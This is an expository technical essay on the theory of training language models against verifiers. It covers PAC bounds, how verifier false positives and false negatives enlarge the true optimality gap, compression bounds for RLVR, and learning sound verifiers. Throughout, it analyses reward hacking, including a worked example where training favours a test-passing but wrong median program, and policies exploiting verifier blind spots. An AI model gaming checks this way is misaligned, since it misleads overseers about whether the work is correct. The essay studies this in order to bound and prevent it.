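# Training a policy against a verifier: learning guarantees, and how verifier error bounds the true optimality gap

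## Policies, verifiers and the optimality gap

Training against a verifier is a way to improve a language model after its initial training. The model writes responses to prompts, an automatic procedure (the verifier) scores them, and a learning algorithm changes the model so that it produces high-scoring responses more often. When the score comes from a programmed check, such as comparing a final answer with a key or running code against tests, the method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier error, traces the term to the Tülu 3 training recipe and the method's popularity to the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1.

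Learning theory offers guarantees that, given enough samples, a model trained this way comes close to the best model the procedure could have found. Closeness here is measured by the verifier's scores, the only feedback the training procedure uses, but the people who run it care about something else, such as whether the code works.

### One task, two scores

Programming illustrates the difference clearly. HumanEval, a standard benchmark, consists of 164 Python problems. According to *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026), each problem gives the model a function signature and a short description, and a solution counts as correct only if it passes every test in a hidden suite.

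In a hypothetical task of this kind, a model must write a function that prints the median of a list of numbers. The suite has three tests, all with lists that happen to have an odd number of entries. The test program compares the printed text with the expected text. Suppose the model writes one of four programs.

| Program | Correct? (r*) | Passes? (v) | Share before training | Share after training |
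|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: handles odd and even lists | 1 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| B: sorts, prints the middle entry, wrong on even lists | 0 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| C: forgets to sort | 0 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.02 |
| D: correct, but prints 3.0 where the test expects 3 | 1 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.00 |

A prompt x is a task, and the prompt distribution μ gives the probability of each task. A policy π gives each possible response y a probability π(y | x), so a language model with fixed weights is a policy. The policy class Π is the set of policies that training could return, such as all those that one network architecture can express. The reference policy π_ref is the model before this round of training. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) use essentially this set-up in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, and treat a whole response as a single action with a single reward at the end, which suits a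 model that answers once and then stops.

The true reward r*(x, y) is the quality one cares about, a number between 0 and 1. For the median task it is 1 if the program is right on every list and 0 otherwise. The verifier v(x, y) is the function that scores responses during training in its place. Averaging each of them over prompts from μ and responses from π gives the true value and the verifier value:

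J(π) = E[r*(x, y)]  and  J_v(π) = E[v(x, y)].

Let π* be the policy in Π with the highest true value J, π_v the policy in Π with the highest verifier value J_v, and π̂ the policy that training returns. The optimality gap is J(π*) − J(π̂), and the verifier gap is J_v(π_v) − J_v(π̂).

In the table, training raises the verifier value from 0.50 to 0.98 but lowers the true value from 0.40 to 0.28, which is reward hacking. If Π contains a policy that always writes program A, the verifier gap is 0.02 and the optimality gap is 0.72.

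### What a PAC guarantee promises

PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". Steier (2025) traces the idea to Valiant's work on supervised classification in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, and later researchers applied it to reinforcement learning. A PAC guarantee means that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the procedure returns a policy π̂ with J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ ε.

Here ε is the tolerated loss. At ε = 0.05, the trained model solves, on average, at most five fewer tasks per hundred than the best policy in Π. The risk that unrepresentative samples lead to a gap above ε is δ. At δ = 0.05, if one repeated the whole procedure many times on fresh samples, at most about one run in twenty would end with a gap above ε. This does not mean that 95% of the model's programs work.

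A small case shows where sample sizes come from. Let Π be 100 saved checkpoints of one model. Each checkpoint writes m programs for fresh random prompts, and the procedure keeps the checkpoint with the best average score. Li (2025), in *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, gives this as an easy route to a guarantee, at a total cost of order |Π|/ε² up to logarithms. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average of m independent scores in [0, 1] strays from its expectation. It implies that all 100 averages lie within ε/2 of their expectations, with probability at least 1 − δ, once

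m ≥ (2/ε²) · ln(2|Π|/δ).

The winner's average is at least as high as the best checkpoint's, and each average is within ε/2 of that checkpoint's expected score, so the winner's expected score is within ε of the best. With ε = δ = 0.05, this takes 6,636 programs per checkpoint, or 663,600 in all. Cutting δ to 0.005 raises the number per checkpoint by only 28%, to 8,478, whereas halving ε quadruples it.

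Nobody can enumerate a neural network's policies this way, and Li reports a lower bound that rules out a general shortcut. For some policy classes, any procedure needs a number of samples that grows with the smallest of the number of policies, the number of possible action sequences, and the number of states times the number of actions. For programs of 100 tokens over a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about 10^470 sequences. Guarantees for language models therefore rely on extra structure. Steier reads nearly every bound in the field as a product of a coverage factor (how well the data represent what a good policy does), a complexity factor for the class, 1/ε² and log(1/δ). The product also includes a power of the number of steps, which drops out when the whole response counts as one step.

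Theorems differ in what they count as a sample, and the number of samples required depends on that choice. In *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025) separately count prompts, queries to the reward source and responses that the algorithm draws from a model. These counts can differ greatly. For a simple family of policies, they cite an algorithm that needs only a modest number of reward queries even when π_ref almost never produces a good response. They also prove that the number of model draws must grow as good responses get rarer, up to a ceiling that depends on how strongly the objective ties the policy to π_ref.

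Another unit that matters when training against a verifier is the labelled response, one for which somebody has established r* itself. Labelling takes more work than a verifier call, which runs three tests on the median task, because a reviewer must read the program or a far larger test suite must be run on it. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes settings where the learner can query anything from offline settings, where it has only a fixed data set. Training against a verifier usually mixes the two, since the learner can query v on any response but can learn r* only from a limited set of labels, if there are any.

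The optimality gap also depends on which policy π̂ is compared with. Under realizability, Π contains a policy that is optimal for the task among all policies. Foster and colleagues make this assumption for the optimum of an objective that also penalizes the policy for moving away from π_ref. An agnostic guarantee drops the assumption and compares π̂ only with the best policy in Π, so it applies more widely but is weaker. For example, if the best setting of the weights solves 60% of the tasks, a model that solves 58% has an agnostic gap of 0.02 but still fails 42% of them. The corresponding realizability assumption for learned verifiers is that the class of candidate scoring functions contains r*. Neither assumption implies the other.

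### Kinds of verifier, and two kinds of mistake

An exact checker agrees with r* on every prompt and response, so whether a checker is exact depends on what one takes r* to be. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) gives passing a unit test suite as one possible r*, and on that reading the three median tests are exact by definition. Among checkers that are not exact by definition, proof assistants come closest. But Gupta and Joshi point out that the kernel of Lean, a widely used proof assistant, certifies only that a proof establishes the formal statement. A valid proof can still be a wrong answer if somebody mistranslated the intended problem into that statement.

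An incomplete checker tests only part of what r* requires. A test suite is incomplete whenever r* means correctness on all valid inputs, because it runs only finitely many of them. Adding tests catches more errors. HumanEval+ adds roughly 764 tests to each HumanEval problem, according to *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation*, and *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023), which introduced the extension, reports that it caught a significant amount of wrong code that had previously gone undetected. These results make it hard to accept the premise of *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and Gangadharan, 2026) that verifiers in mathematics and code are exact and that problems start outside those fields. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) starts from a better premise, that a programmed verifier is software and a policy optimised against it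 can learn its bugs.

A learned scorer is a model fitted to labelled responses or to people's preferences between responses. It can grade qualities that nobody can write a test for, such as helpfulness. Huang and colleagues, in the best-of-N paper, measure its quality by its mean squared difference from r* on responses from π_ref. With pass-or-fail scores, this is the share of responses that the verifier misgrades. The same measure applies to the median suite, although it isn't a learned scorer, and gives 0.30 before training (programs B and D) and 0.70 after.

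Pass-or-fail verifiers make two kinds of mistake. A false positive, or accepted error, is a wrong response that passes, like program B. A false negative is a correct response that fails, like program D. Gupta and Joshi define the rates as conditional probabilities:

ρ₊ = P(v = 1 | r* = 0)  and  ρ₋ = P(v = 0 | r* = 1).

Under the reference policy in the table, ρ₊ is 0.20/0.60, or one third, and ρ₋ is 0.10/0.40, or one quarter. After training, ρ₊ is 0.70/0.72, or about 97%, and ρ₋ is zero, even though the suite is the same. Error rates therefore depend on both the verifier and the policy, so a rate measured in an audit of one model's responses may not hold for another's.

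A test suite's errors are also systematic. Program B passes every time because no test contains an even list. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) finds that the false positives in a suite people train on are tied to particular tasks and persist across attempts. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) builds similarly systematic errors into the verifiers for its experiments. One variant rejects correct answers that contain a certain formatting mark, and another accepts any response that contains a chosen keyword.

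What counts as a mistake again depends on r*. Gupta and Joshi note that if r* requires valid reasoning, a right answer reached through flawed steps is a false positive, even though a check of the final answer alone would accept it.

### Three ways to use a verifier

In reinforcement learning, the policy writes responses, the verifier scores them, and the algorithm shifts probability towards the ones that scored well. GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), the algorithm behind DeepSeek-R1, draws a group of responses to one prompt. It computes each response's weight by subtracting the group's mean score from the response's score and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If two programs out of eight pass, those two each get a weight of about +1.73 and the other six about −0.58. If the two passing programs are A and B, they get the same weight. If all eight fail, the weights are all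 zero and the group provides no learning signal.

Best-of-N draws N responses from π_ref, without changing the model, and returns the one with the highest verifier score. On the median task, with N = 8 and ties broken at random, the chance that no program passes is 0.5⁸, or 0.4%, so the verifier value is 0.996, but the true value is 0.598. Drawing more programs barely raises the true value, because three in five passing programs are A and two in five are B, however large N is.

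Filtering draws many responses from π_ref, discards those that fail the verifier, and trains the model to imitate the rest. A model that imitated the filtered programs perfectly would write A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time, so its verifier value would be 1 and its true value 0.60.

Best-of-N and filtering both improve on the reference policy's true value of 0.40 here, despite the flawed suite, because they keep passing programs in the same proportions as π_ref. (This protection disappears with a learned scorer that gives graded scores, because the scorer's largest error may determine which response ranks first.) Reinforcement learning need not preserve these proportions. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, split responses into correct, hacked (wrong but accepted) and rejected, and observe that the training objective depends only on the total probability of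 acceptance. A policy that produces only A, only B or any mixture of the two therefore scores a perfect 1. Which mixture a run reaches depends on the starting model and the training dynamics.

### From the verifier gap to the true gap

Most sample-complexity theorems for post-training have one reward function in them. For Foster and colleagues it stands for the feedback source that the algorithm queries, a verifier or a human labeller. Put the test suite in that place and the theorem is perfectly sound. With enough samples, and with probability at least 1 − δ,

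J_v(π_v) − J_v(π̂) ≤ ε.

This guarantee covers only passing tests, and so does the checkpoint calculation. Grading 663,600 programs is enough to find a checkpoint whose pass rate on the suite is within 0.05 of the best, and grading more would only make that comparison more precise. The optimality gap also includes the verifier's errors on the responses of π* and π̂, which further verifier calls do not reduce.

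Knowing that the verifier did well on a sample of ordinary responses is not enough either. In *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2025) study verifiers that learn to find the first faulty step in a written argument. They warn that a small error rate on random arguments does not make a verifier secure against a model that rewrites the rejected step and resubmits until something passes. Repeated attempts give the model many chances to hit a verifier mistake, and the rewritten arguments may no longer resemble the ones on which the verifier was accurate. Their stronger requirement is that, for most problems, the verifier accept no faulty argument at all.

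Test suites and reward models can rarely meet a requirement that strong. The question is therefore which weaker conditions on the verifier's errors, and on how far training moves the policy, still guarantee that J(π*) − J(π̂) is small when the verifier gap is small, and how small.

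## The guarantee when the verifier is accurate everywhere

The simplest condition on a verifier limits its error on every prompt and response. Let the uniform error ε_v be the largest difference between v(x, y) and r*(x, y) over all prompts and responses, including responses no model has written. If ε_v is small, a policy close to the best on the verifier's scores is also close to the best on the true reward.

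### Splitting the gap into three terms

Adding and subtracting the verifier values of π* and π̂ gives an identity:

J(π*) − J(π̂) = [J(π*) − J_v(π*)] + [J_v(π*) − J_v(π̂)] + [J_v(π̂) − J(π̂)].

The left bracket is the amount by which the verifier underestimates the best policy, and the right bracket is the amount by which it overestimates the trained policy. The middle bracket, a difference between two verifier values, is at most the verifier gap J_v(π_v) − J_v(π̂), because π* belongs to Π and so cannot score higher than π_v on the verifier. We call this gap the optimisation error, ε_opt.

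On the median task, where π* always writes program A, the three bracketed terms are 0, 0.02 and 0.70, which add up to the optimality gap of 0.72. Nearly all of the gap is unearned credit, and better optimisation could remove at most 0.02 of it.

If v and r* never differ by more than ε_v, their averages can't either, whichever policy writes the responses. The left and right brackets are therefore at most ε_v each, and

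J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ 2ε_v + ε_opt.

The factor of 2 is necessary. Suppose one answer is worth 0.53 and another 0.47, and the verifier gives both 0.50. The uniform error is 0.03, but training may settle on the worse answer, which is worth 0.06 less. The gap reaches twice the error only if the verifier underrates the better answer and overrates the worse one. An error shared by all answers to a prompt is harmless. For example, a verifier that adds 0.2 to every answer's true reward has a uniform error of 0.2 but ranks policies exactly as r* does. We can therefore subtract from v any amount that depends only on the prompt before measuring ε_v, which can make the bound much smaller.

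Verifier errors can accumulate in tasks with many steps. In a discounted decision process, an agent moves through a series of states, collects a reward at each step, and gives the reward t steps ahead a weight of γ^t, with γ below 1. An error of at most ε_v per step can add up to ε_v(1 + γ + γ² + …) = ε_v/(1 − γ) over a run, so the optimality gap is at most 2ε_v/(1 − γ) plus the optimisation error.

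*Value Alignment Verification* (Brown, Schneider and colleagues, 2021) proves the same bound, but starts from a tolerated loss ε and works back to the reward error that it allows. Its Lemma 2 shows that a perfectly rational agent, meaning one with zero optimisation error, loses at most ε by the human's standard if its reward function is within ε(1 − γ)/2 of the human's in every state. The guarantee holds from any starting state and in every environment with the same human reward function. The proof uses an adversary who lowers the reward as far as allowed in the states that the human's best policy visits, and raises it in the states that the agent visits. If both policies visit a state, the adversary can't do both there, because an error in that state's reward affects both policies in the same direction.

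Whether this bound is useful depends on the scale of the rewards. With γ = 0.99 and ε_v = 0.03, it equals 6. If every step can earn up to 1, the largest possible return is 100, and a loss of 6 is modest. But if the only true reward is 1 for finishing the task, and a step-by-step scorer errs by 0.03 at each step, the bound is useless because the loss cannot exceed 1. Scoring the whole response once, as a test suite does, avoids the factor of 1/(1 − γ).

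### Adding the sampling error

Suppose that Π is finite and the procedure picks the policy with the best average verifier score on m random prompts. The argument that gave the sample size for the 100 checkpoints (Hoeffding's inequality for each policy, then a union bound, which adds up their failure probabilities) now gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ 2ε_v + 2 · √( ln(2|Π|/δ) / (2m) ).

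For a million policies, 10,000 prompts and δ = 0.05, the sampling term is about 0.06. A uniform error of 0.03 adds another 0.06.

| Prompts | Sampling term | Verifier term | Bound on the optimality gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.247 |
| 10,000 | 0.059 | 0.060 | 0.119 |
| 100,000 | 0.019 | 0.060 | 0.079 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.006 | 0.060 | 0.066 |

Past 10,000 prompts, most of the bound comes from verifier error, and adding more prompts can't bring the bound below 0.06. The size of the policy class matters much less. With 10,000 prompts, going from a million policies to a trillion raises the sampling term from 0.059 to 0.079.

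All the policies can answer the same prompts, because a union bound doesn't need their scores to be independent. Ng and Jordan (2013), in *PEGASUS*, reuse the randomness as well. They draw a set of "scenarios", each consisting of a starting state and a list of random numbers. Fixing a scenario determines every policy's run in it, so one set of scenarios gives a value estimate for every policy in the class. Finding the best policy then means maximizing a deterministic function. When there are two actions, the number of scenarios needed depends on how many patterns of action the class can produce, not on the number of states. They also show that with infinitely many actions, a simple policy class is no longer enough to limit the number of scenarios needed.

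### Pass-or-fail rewards

If v and r* take only the values 0 and 1, they differ by 1 wherever they disagree, so a single mistake makes ε_v equal to 1. The bound is then at least 2, which is uninformative because the gap cannot exceed 1. This is true even if the verifier makes only one mistake among a billion responses.

This is the normal case for test suites. If r* means correctness on all inputs, an incorrect program can pass by looking up the suite's inputs in a table and printing the expected outputs, even if it fails on every other input. Adding tests leaves ε_v at 1, because a program with a longer table would still pass.

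An audit couldn't establish that ε_v is zero either, since 10,000 correct verdicts don't rule out a wrong one elsewhere. Similarly, Brown and colleagues prove that no finite number of observed actions can establish that a black-box policy is exactly aligned, because a policy that acts at random could choose the optimal action every time by chance.

A more useful bound counts each mistake by how often the relevant policy runs into it. For a policy π, define the false-negative mass and the false-positive mass as

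FN(π) = P(r* = 1, v = 0)  and  FP(π) = P(r* = 0, v = 1).

The false-negative and false-positive masses are shares of all the policy's responses, whereas ρ₋ is a share of its correct responses and ρ₊ is a share of its wrong ones. The false-positive mass is therefore ρ₊ times the share of responses that are wrong, so a high ρ₊ does little damage when the policy is rarely wrong.

Rejected correct answers pull the verifier value below the true value, and accepted wrong answers push it above, so J(π) − J_v(π) = FN(π) − FP(π). Putting this into the left and right brackets, and dropping the two terms that can only reduce the gap, gives

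J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ FN(π*) + FP(π̂) + ε_opt.

On the median task the right-hand side is 0 + 0.70 + 0.02, so here the bound is exact.

A false negative adds to the bound only if the best policy, π*, produces the rejected answer. When several policies are equally good, the bound holds with any of them as π*, so we can choose the one whose answers the verifier rejects least often. For example, the suite's rejection of program D adds nothing to the bound if Π contains a policy that writes program A instead. A false positive adds to the bound only if π̂ produces the accepted answer.

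Which term is larger depends on the kind of verifier. According to *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025), rule-based checkers in mathematics often reject valid answers because their matching rules are brittle, while language-model judges tend to credit wrong solutions. A brittle checker mainly raises FN(π*), and a lenient judge mainly raises FP(π̂).

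*Before the Model Learns the Bug* tracks a "reward-correctness gap", the mean verifier reward minus the correctness rate according to a stricter verifier. This gap estimates the right bracket, FP − FN, so mistakes in opposite directions cancel. On the median task before training, it would be only 0.10, although the suite misgrades 30% of the programs. The paper acknowledges that the stricter verifier is itself a stand-in for the truth, and claims zero false-positive rates only for the cases it generated.

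### Errors on the trained policy's responses

Before training, nobody can sample from π̂ to measure FP(π̂). An audit at that stage can only use other responses, usually those of π_ref, so on the median task it would miss the rise from 0.20 to 0.70.

Gupta and Joshi observe that almost all the error rates in their survey come from fixed sets of outputs. They cite one verifier that grades without a reference answer. Its true negative rate (the share of wrong answers it rejects) falls from 0.68 to 0.17 as the model writing the answers gets stronger. If a policy is wrong on 30% of prompts, its false-positive mass is about 0.10 at the first rate and 0.25 at the second.

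Training can raise the false-positive rate even further. In one experiment in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, the verifier accepted wrong numerical answers within an interval on one side of the right answer, and training drove the false-positive rate close to 1. A low error rate in an audit before training therefore does not give an upper bound on FP(π̂).

The false-negative mass of π* has a milder version of this problem. The verifier that Gupta and Joshi cite rejected 49.0% of the correct responses to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. The best policy, π*, presumably solves more hard problems than π_ref does. If so, an audit of π_ref's correct answers would understate how many of π*'s correct answers the verifier rejects.

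After training, people can sample responses from π̂ and determine r* for each by hand. With 1,000 labelled responses, the true false-positive mass is at most 0.039 above the measured value, at 95% confidence. The same labels also give a direct estimate of J(π̂), so the bound is then useful mainly for comparing π̂ with π*.

A theorem can avoid this difficulty by assuming that the verifier is accurate on the trained policy's own responses, and the assumption is easy to miss. *RLAF* (Alinejad, Velasquez and colleagues, 2025) trains agents on tasks whose subgoals must be completed in a certain order, such as finding a key before opening a chest. A finite automaton tracks progress through the subgoals and ranks pairs of runs. The method uses these rankings to learn a reward function, which acts as the verifier, and a standard algorithm then maximises it. Theorem 5.1 of the paper bounds the optimality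 gap by ε_r + ε_t.

Alinejad and colleagues assume that the learned reward's total over a run is within ε_r of the true total for most runs from a "coverage distribution", which is the distribution that supplied the pairs. In the simpler variant of their method, a random policy generates those runs.

The proof then goes through the same three brackets. For the right bracket, it uses accuracy within ε_r on the trained policy's runs and puts any remaining error, described as residual misalignment or low-probability outliers, into ε_t. But none of the assumptions limits ε_t. Suppose the learned reward is exact on 99% of runs from the coverage distribution and too high by 1 on the rest. Training maximises the learned reward, so the trained policy may produce only overrated runs, in which case ε_t is 1. The theorem holds if ε_t is large enough, but it guarantees near-optimality only if we already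 assume that the learned reward is accurate on the trained policy's runs. In the other variant, the learner keeps collecting rankings on the current policy's runs. That probably helps in practice, but the theorem doesn't model it.

### Compression bounds for large models

The finite-class bound is too loose to be useful for neural networks, even with an exact verifier. A network with four billion 16-bit weights has 2^(64 billion) possible settings, so with 10,000 prompts the sampling term is about 3,000.

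PAC-Bayes bounds weight possible models by a prior probability assigned before seeing any data. The less probable the trained model was under that prior, the looser the bound, regardless of how training found the model. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, apply this approach to RLVR and describe their bounds as the first for billion-parameter models trained with RLVR that are tight enough to be informative.

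Their prior favours models with short descriptions. Since the base model is fixed in advance, only the change that training makes to it needs describing. If a computer can store that change in C bits, then for rewards between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ,

J_v(π̂) ≥ (average training score) − (1 + 1/√n) · √( (C ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln(2/δ)) / (2m) ).

The average is over m training prompts with n responses to each. The proof uses Hoeffding's inequality and a union bound again, but it gives updates with shorter descriptions a larger share of the failure probability δ. Picking one policy out of a million takes 20 bits, so C ln 2 has the same role as ln|Π| in the finite-class bound.

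The randomness of text generation is an obstacle because the distribution of responses changes with the model. Zhu and colleagues use the Gumbel-max trick, which adds independent noise from a fixed distribution to every token's score and picks the token with the highest total. Each token is chosen with the same probability as when sampling directly from the model. With the noise drawn in advance, the response is a deterministic function of the prompt, the noise and the update, much as in Ng and Jordan's scenarios. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2019), in *On the Generalization Gap in Reparameterizable Reinforcement Learning*, had already derived PAC-Bayes bounds for reinforcement learning by moving the randomness outside the policy, but according to Zhu and colleagues their results covered only simulations with small networks.

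The bound is useful only if C is tiny. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason to think this is possible. The paper uses TinyLoRA, which adjusts a frozen network through a handful of trainable numbers. Training 13 numbers (26 bytes) brought an 8-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to 91% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. Supervised fine-tuning needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to do as well.

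Zhu and colleagues first train a teacher from Qwen3.5-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, using reinforcement learning with LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices to a frozen network. They then train a student on its own responses, with feedback from the teacher on every token. The student is the same base model with 16 trainable TinyLoRA numbers at each of 249 places, or 3,984 in all. Finally, they round each number to one of five levels and compress the result. The student keeps 84–97% of the teacher's accuracy, and its update takes up less than a kilobyte.

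| Task | Verifier | Prompts | Update size in bits | Deduction from measured score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | symbolic comparison of answers | 456,285 | 7,726 | 0.11 |
| Programming | unit tests | 504,885 | 3,426 | 0.08 |
| General knowledge | exact match of the final answer | 438,908 | 3,710 | 0.08 |
| Text-to-SQL | same result as a reference query | 2,544,390 | 7,987 | 0.06 |

The deductions come from putting the published sizes into the formula at δ = 0.05. They include 0.02 because Zhu and colleagues estimated the average score from a subsample of 4,096 prompts, with 64 responses to each. The results agree with the paper's report that the bounds lie 6 to 11 percentage points below the student's accuracy. The bounds also exceed the base model's accuracy by 9 to 51 points. The largest gain is in Text-to-SQL, where the model turns a question into a database query. An appendix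 gives a bound of 0.56 for this task, compared with accuracies of 0.04 for the base model and 0.64 for the student. The gap between the bound and the student's accuracy is slightly wider than the formula gives for a pass-or-fail score.

These results depend on both the compression and the size of the data sets. With 10,000 maths prompts, the compression part of the deduction alone would be 0.58. Even the smallest ordinary LoRA update to the same model gave no informative bound at any level of rounding. Training the TinyLoRA student by reinforcement learning, without the teacher, lowered the bounds by 15% on average.

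An ordinary test set gives a better certificate than the compression bound. Zhu and colleagues prove, in a theorem meant for new domains, that the compression term disappears when the test prompts played no part in choosing the model. With 4,096 such prompts and 64 responses to each, the deduction is 0.024 for a model of any size, including the uncompressed teacher. Unused prompts were plentiful, since a run of 200 steps with 64 prompts each uses at most 12,800. The compression bound is more interesting as an explanation, because it shows that a student whose update fits in a kilobyte can't owe most of its gain in Text-to-SQL to memorised training prompts.

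That explanation assumes the base model is independent of the prompts. Many of the maths problems are public and may have been in Qwen's pre-training data, in which case the size of the update understates what the model has learned from them. An ordinary test set drawn from the same source would have the same weakness. Zhu and colleagues also acknowledge that the bounds don't carry over to prompts from a different distribution without labelled data from it, and that nobody has shown whether much larger models can be compressed this far without losing accuracy.

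Both kinds of certificate bound J_v, the verifier's reward on new prompts. Zhu and colleagues equate the average reward with task accuracy, which is right only if the verifier is exact. A SQL query with a wrong condition can still return the expected rows from the database it runs on. In general, J(π̂) ≥ J_v(π̂) − FP(π̂), where J is true accuracy and FP is the fraction of answers that pass but are wrong. If FP were 0.1 for the Text-to-SQL student, the bound of 0.56 would guarantee a true accuracy of only 0.46.

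The certificate also gives only a loose bound on the optimality gap. The best attainable verifier value is at most 1, so a lower bound of 0.56 on J_v(π̂) guarantees only that the optimisation error is at most 0.44 and the optimality gap is at most FN(π*) + FP(π̂) + 0.44.

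## Learning the verifier, and what this costs compared with imitation

People who fit a verifier to labelled examples can try to limit FP(π̂), the wrong responses from the trained policy that the verifier accepts, or FN(π*), the correct responses from the best policy that it rejects. A verifier is sound on a prompt if it accepts no wrong response, and complete if it accepts every correct one.

Soundness is the more valuable target because it covers every policy at once. If a verifier is sound on all but a fraction ε of prompts, FP(π) is at most ε for any policy π, whatever training has done to it. The pass-or-fail bound becomes

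J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ FN(π*) + ε + ε_opt.

Completeness matters less. Any of the best policies can serve as π*, so even a verifier that accepts only one correct response to each prompt adds nothing to FN(π*) if Π contains a policy that always produces that response. Incompleteness is harmful when no policy in Π can produce the responses the verifier accepts, or when training rarely finds them.

### Verifiers learned from random labelled proofs

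In *On Learning Verifiers*, Balcan and colleagues work out how many examples each target requires. The responses are proofs of up to T steps. A candidate verifier takes the problem and the steps so far as input and classifies the latest step as valid or invalid. It accepts a proof if it accepts every step. The learner chooses from a class H of candidates, which contains a perfect verifier h* whose verdicts define r*.

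In the easiest setting, the learner sees random proofs from a distribution D, some correct and some faulty. The label on a faulty proof gives its first faulty step. The learner returns any candidate that agrees with all the labels. A candidate that errs on more than a fraction ε of the proofs from D survives m examples with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, so by a union bound

m = (1/ε) · (ln|H| + ln(1/δ))

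labelled proofs are enough. For a million candidates and ε = δ = 0.05, this is 337. The number grows with 1/ε, not with the 1/ε² of the checkpoint calculation, because H contains a perfect candidate and a single error rules a candidate out. Without a perfect candidate, Hoeffding's inequality gives 14,004 proofs, and the guarantee is only that the error is within 0.05 of the best candidate's. For infinite classes, the VC dimension (the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way) times ln T takes the place of ln|H|, up to a constant.

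This guarantee covers only proofs from D. Suppose H also contains a flawed candidate that agrees with h* except that it accepts every step beginning with the word "clearly". If no proof from D has a wrong step that begins this way, the two candidates agree on every possible training sample. The learner may then return the flawed one, which has zero error over D. A policy trained against it can learn to begin its wrong steps with "clearly", and FP(π̂) can then rise to 1. Even if one proof in 10,000 from D contains such a step, a sample of 337 proofs will include no such proof 97% of the time.

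### Verifiers that reject every faulty proof

Balcan and colleagues call a verifier trustable if, on most new problems, it rejects every faulty proof, including proofs unlike any in the training data. The amount of training data needed to learn one depends on how many correct proofs a problem has.

Suppose first that each problem has at most k correct proofs, that a "gold standard" reasoner supplies all of them for every training problem, and that the set of possible steps is finite. The gold proofs of a problem form a tree. At each point in the tree, the learner labels a step as faulty if it does not continue a gold proof. Every faulty proof leaves the tree at one of these steps, so a candidate that rejects all of them rejects every faulty proof of that problem. Because one training problem thus tests a candidate against all of that problem's faulty proofs, the formula for m stays the same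 but m now counts problems. For a million candidates, 337 problems are enough.

The guarantee depends mainly on the assumption about k. That assumption suits a solver with a fixed branching rule, which produces exactly one trace per problem. But people can word a proof in ordinary language in many ways, and the learned verifier rejects any valid proof outside the gold set. The guarantee also covers only problems from the training distribution, so it doesn't extend to harder ones.

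If correct proofs are numerous, the reasoner can't list them all. The learner then sees one random correct proof per problem and no faulty ones. It must still be sound, but it need only accept a fraction 1 − η of the correct proofs, weighted by how often the reasoner produces them. The method is to keep every candidate that accepts all the sampled proofs, and to accept a new proof only if all the remaining candidates do. Since h* always remains, the verifier never accepts a faulty proof. It does reject correct ones until enough flawed candidates have dropped out. The analysis takes a union bound over the possible sets of remaining candidates. There are 2^|H| such sets, so |H| replaces ln|H|:

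m = (|H| ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (ηε).

With 1,000 candidates, ε = δ = 0.05 and η = 0.1, the three settings compare as follows.

| Training data | What the verifier then does | Samples |
|---|---|---|
| Random labelled proofs, correct and faulty | Judges 95% of proofs from D correctly | 199 |
| All correct proofs of each problem | Judges every proof correctly on 95% of problems | 199 |
| One random correct proof per problem | Never accepts a faulty proof, and accepts 90% of correct ones on 95% of problems | 139,229 |

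Balcan and colleagues prove that better analysis can't remove the linear growth in general. Their example is a single problem whose possible proofs fall into |H| blocks. Candidate i rejects the proofs in block i and accepts all others. One block is faulty, and the learner doesn't know which. Each correct proof rules out only the block it comes from, so after |H|/4 proofs at least three quarters of the blocks could still be the faulty one. A verifier that accepts at least half of the correct proofs must accept some from at least |H|/4 of those remaining blocks, and the faulty block is among these with probability at least one third.

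For neural verifiers, a number of samples linear in |H| is impractical. A 26-byte update, the smallest in the compression results above, already allows 2^208 candidates. But the lower bound is a worst case, and some classes need fewer samples. A number logarithmic in |H| is enough again if the class is intersection-closed, meaning that for any two candidates, it also contains the one that accepts exactly what both accept. For example, suppose each candidate allows some subset of n axioms. The learner allows only the axioms it has seen in correct proofs, and the number of proofs it needs grows with n, although there are 2^n candidates.

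The block construction is hard to learn because the learner sees only correct proofs. A single faulty proof, labelled as such, would identify the bad block. To get one, someone has to look for mistakes, or the verifier has to make a mistake and be corrected.

### Trading one kind of mistake for the other

In *Verify to Amplify* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2026), the verifier learns from its own mistakes. It receives a sequence of problems and proofs, in any order and from any source, including a generator that reacts to earlier verdicts. For each proof, the verifier identifies the first faulty step or accepts the whole proof, and an expert then gives the correct answer. The verifier makes a soundness mistake if it picks a step too late or misses the fault altogether, and a completeness mistake if it picks one too early. The paper bounds the total number of mistakes over any such sequence,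 but still requires that H contain a perfect verifier.

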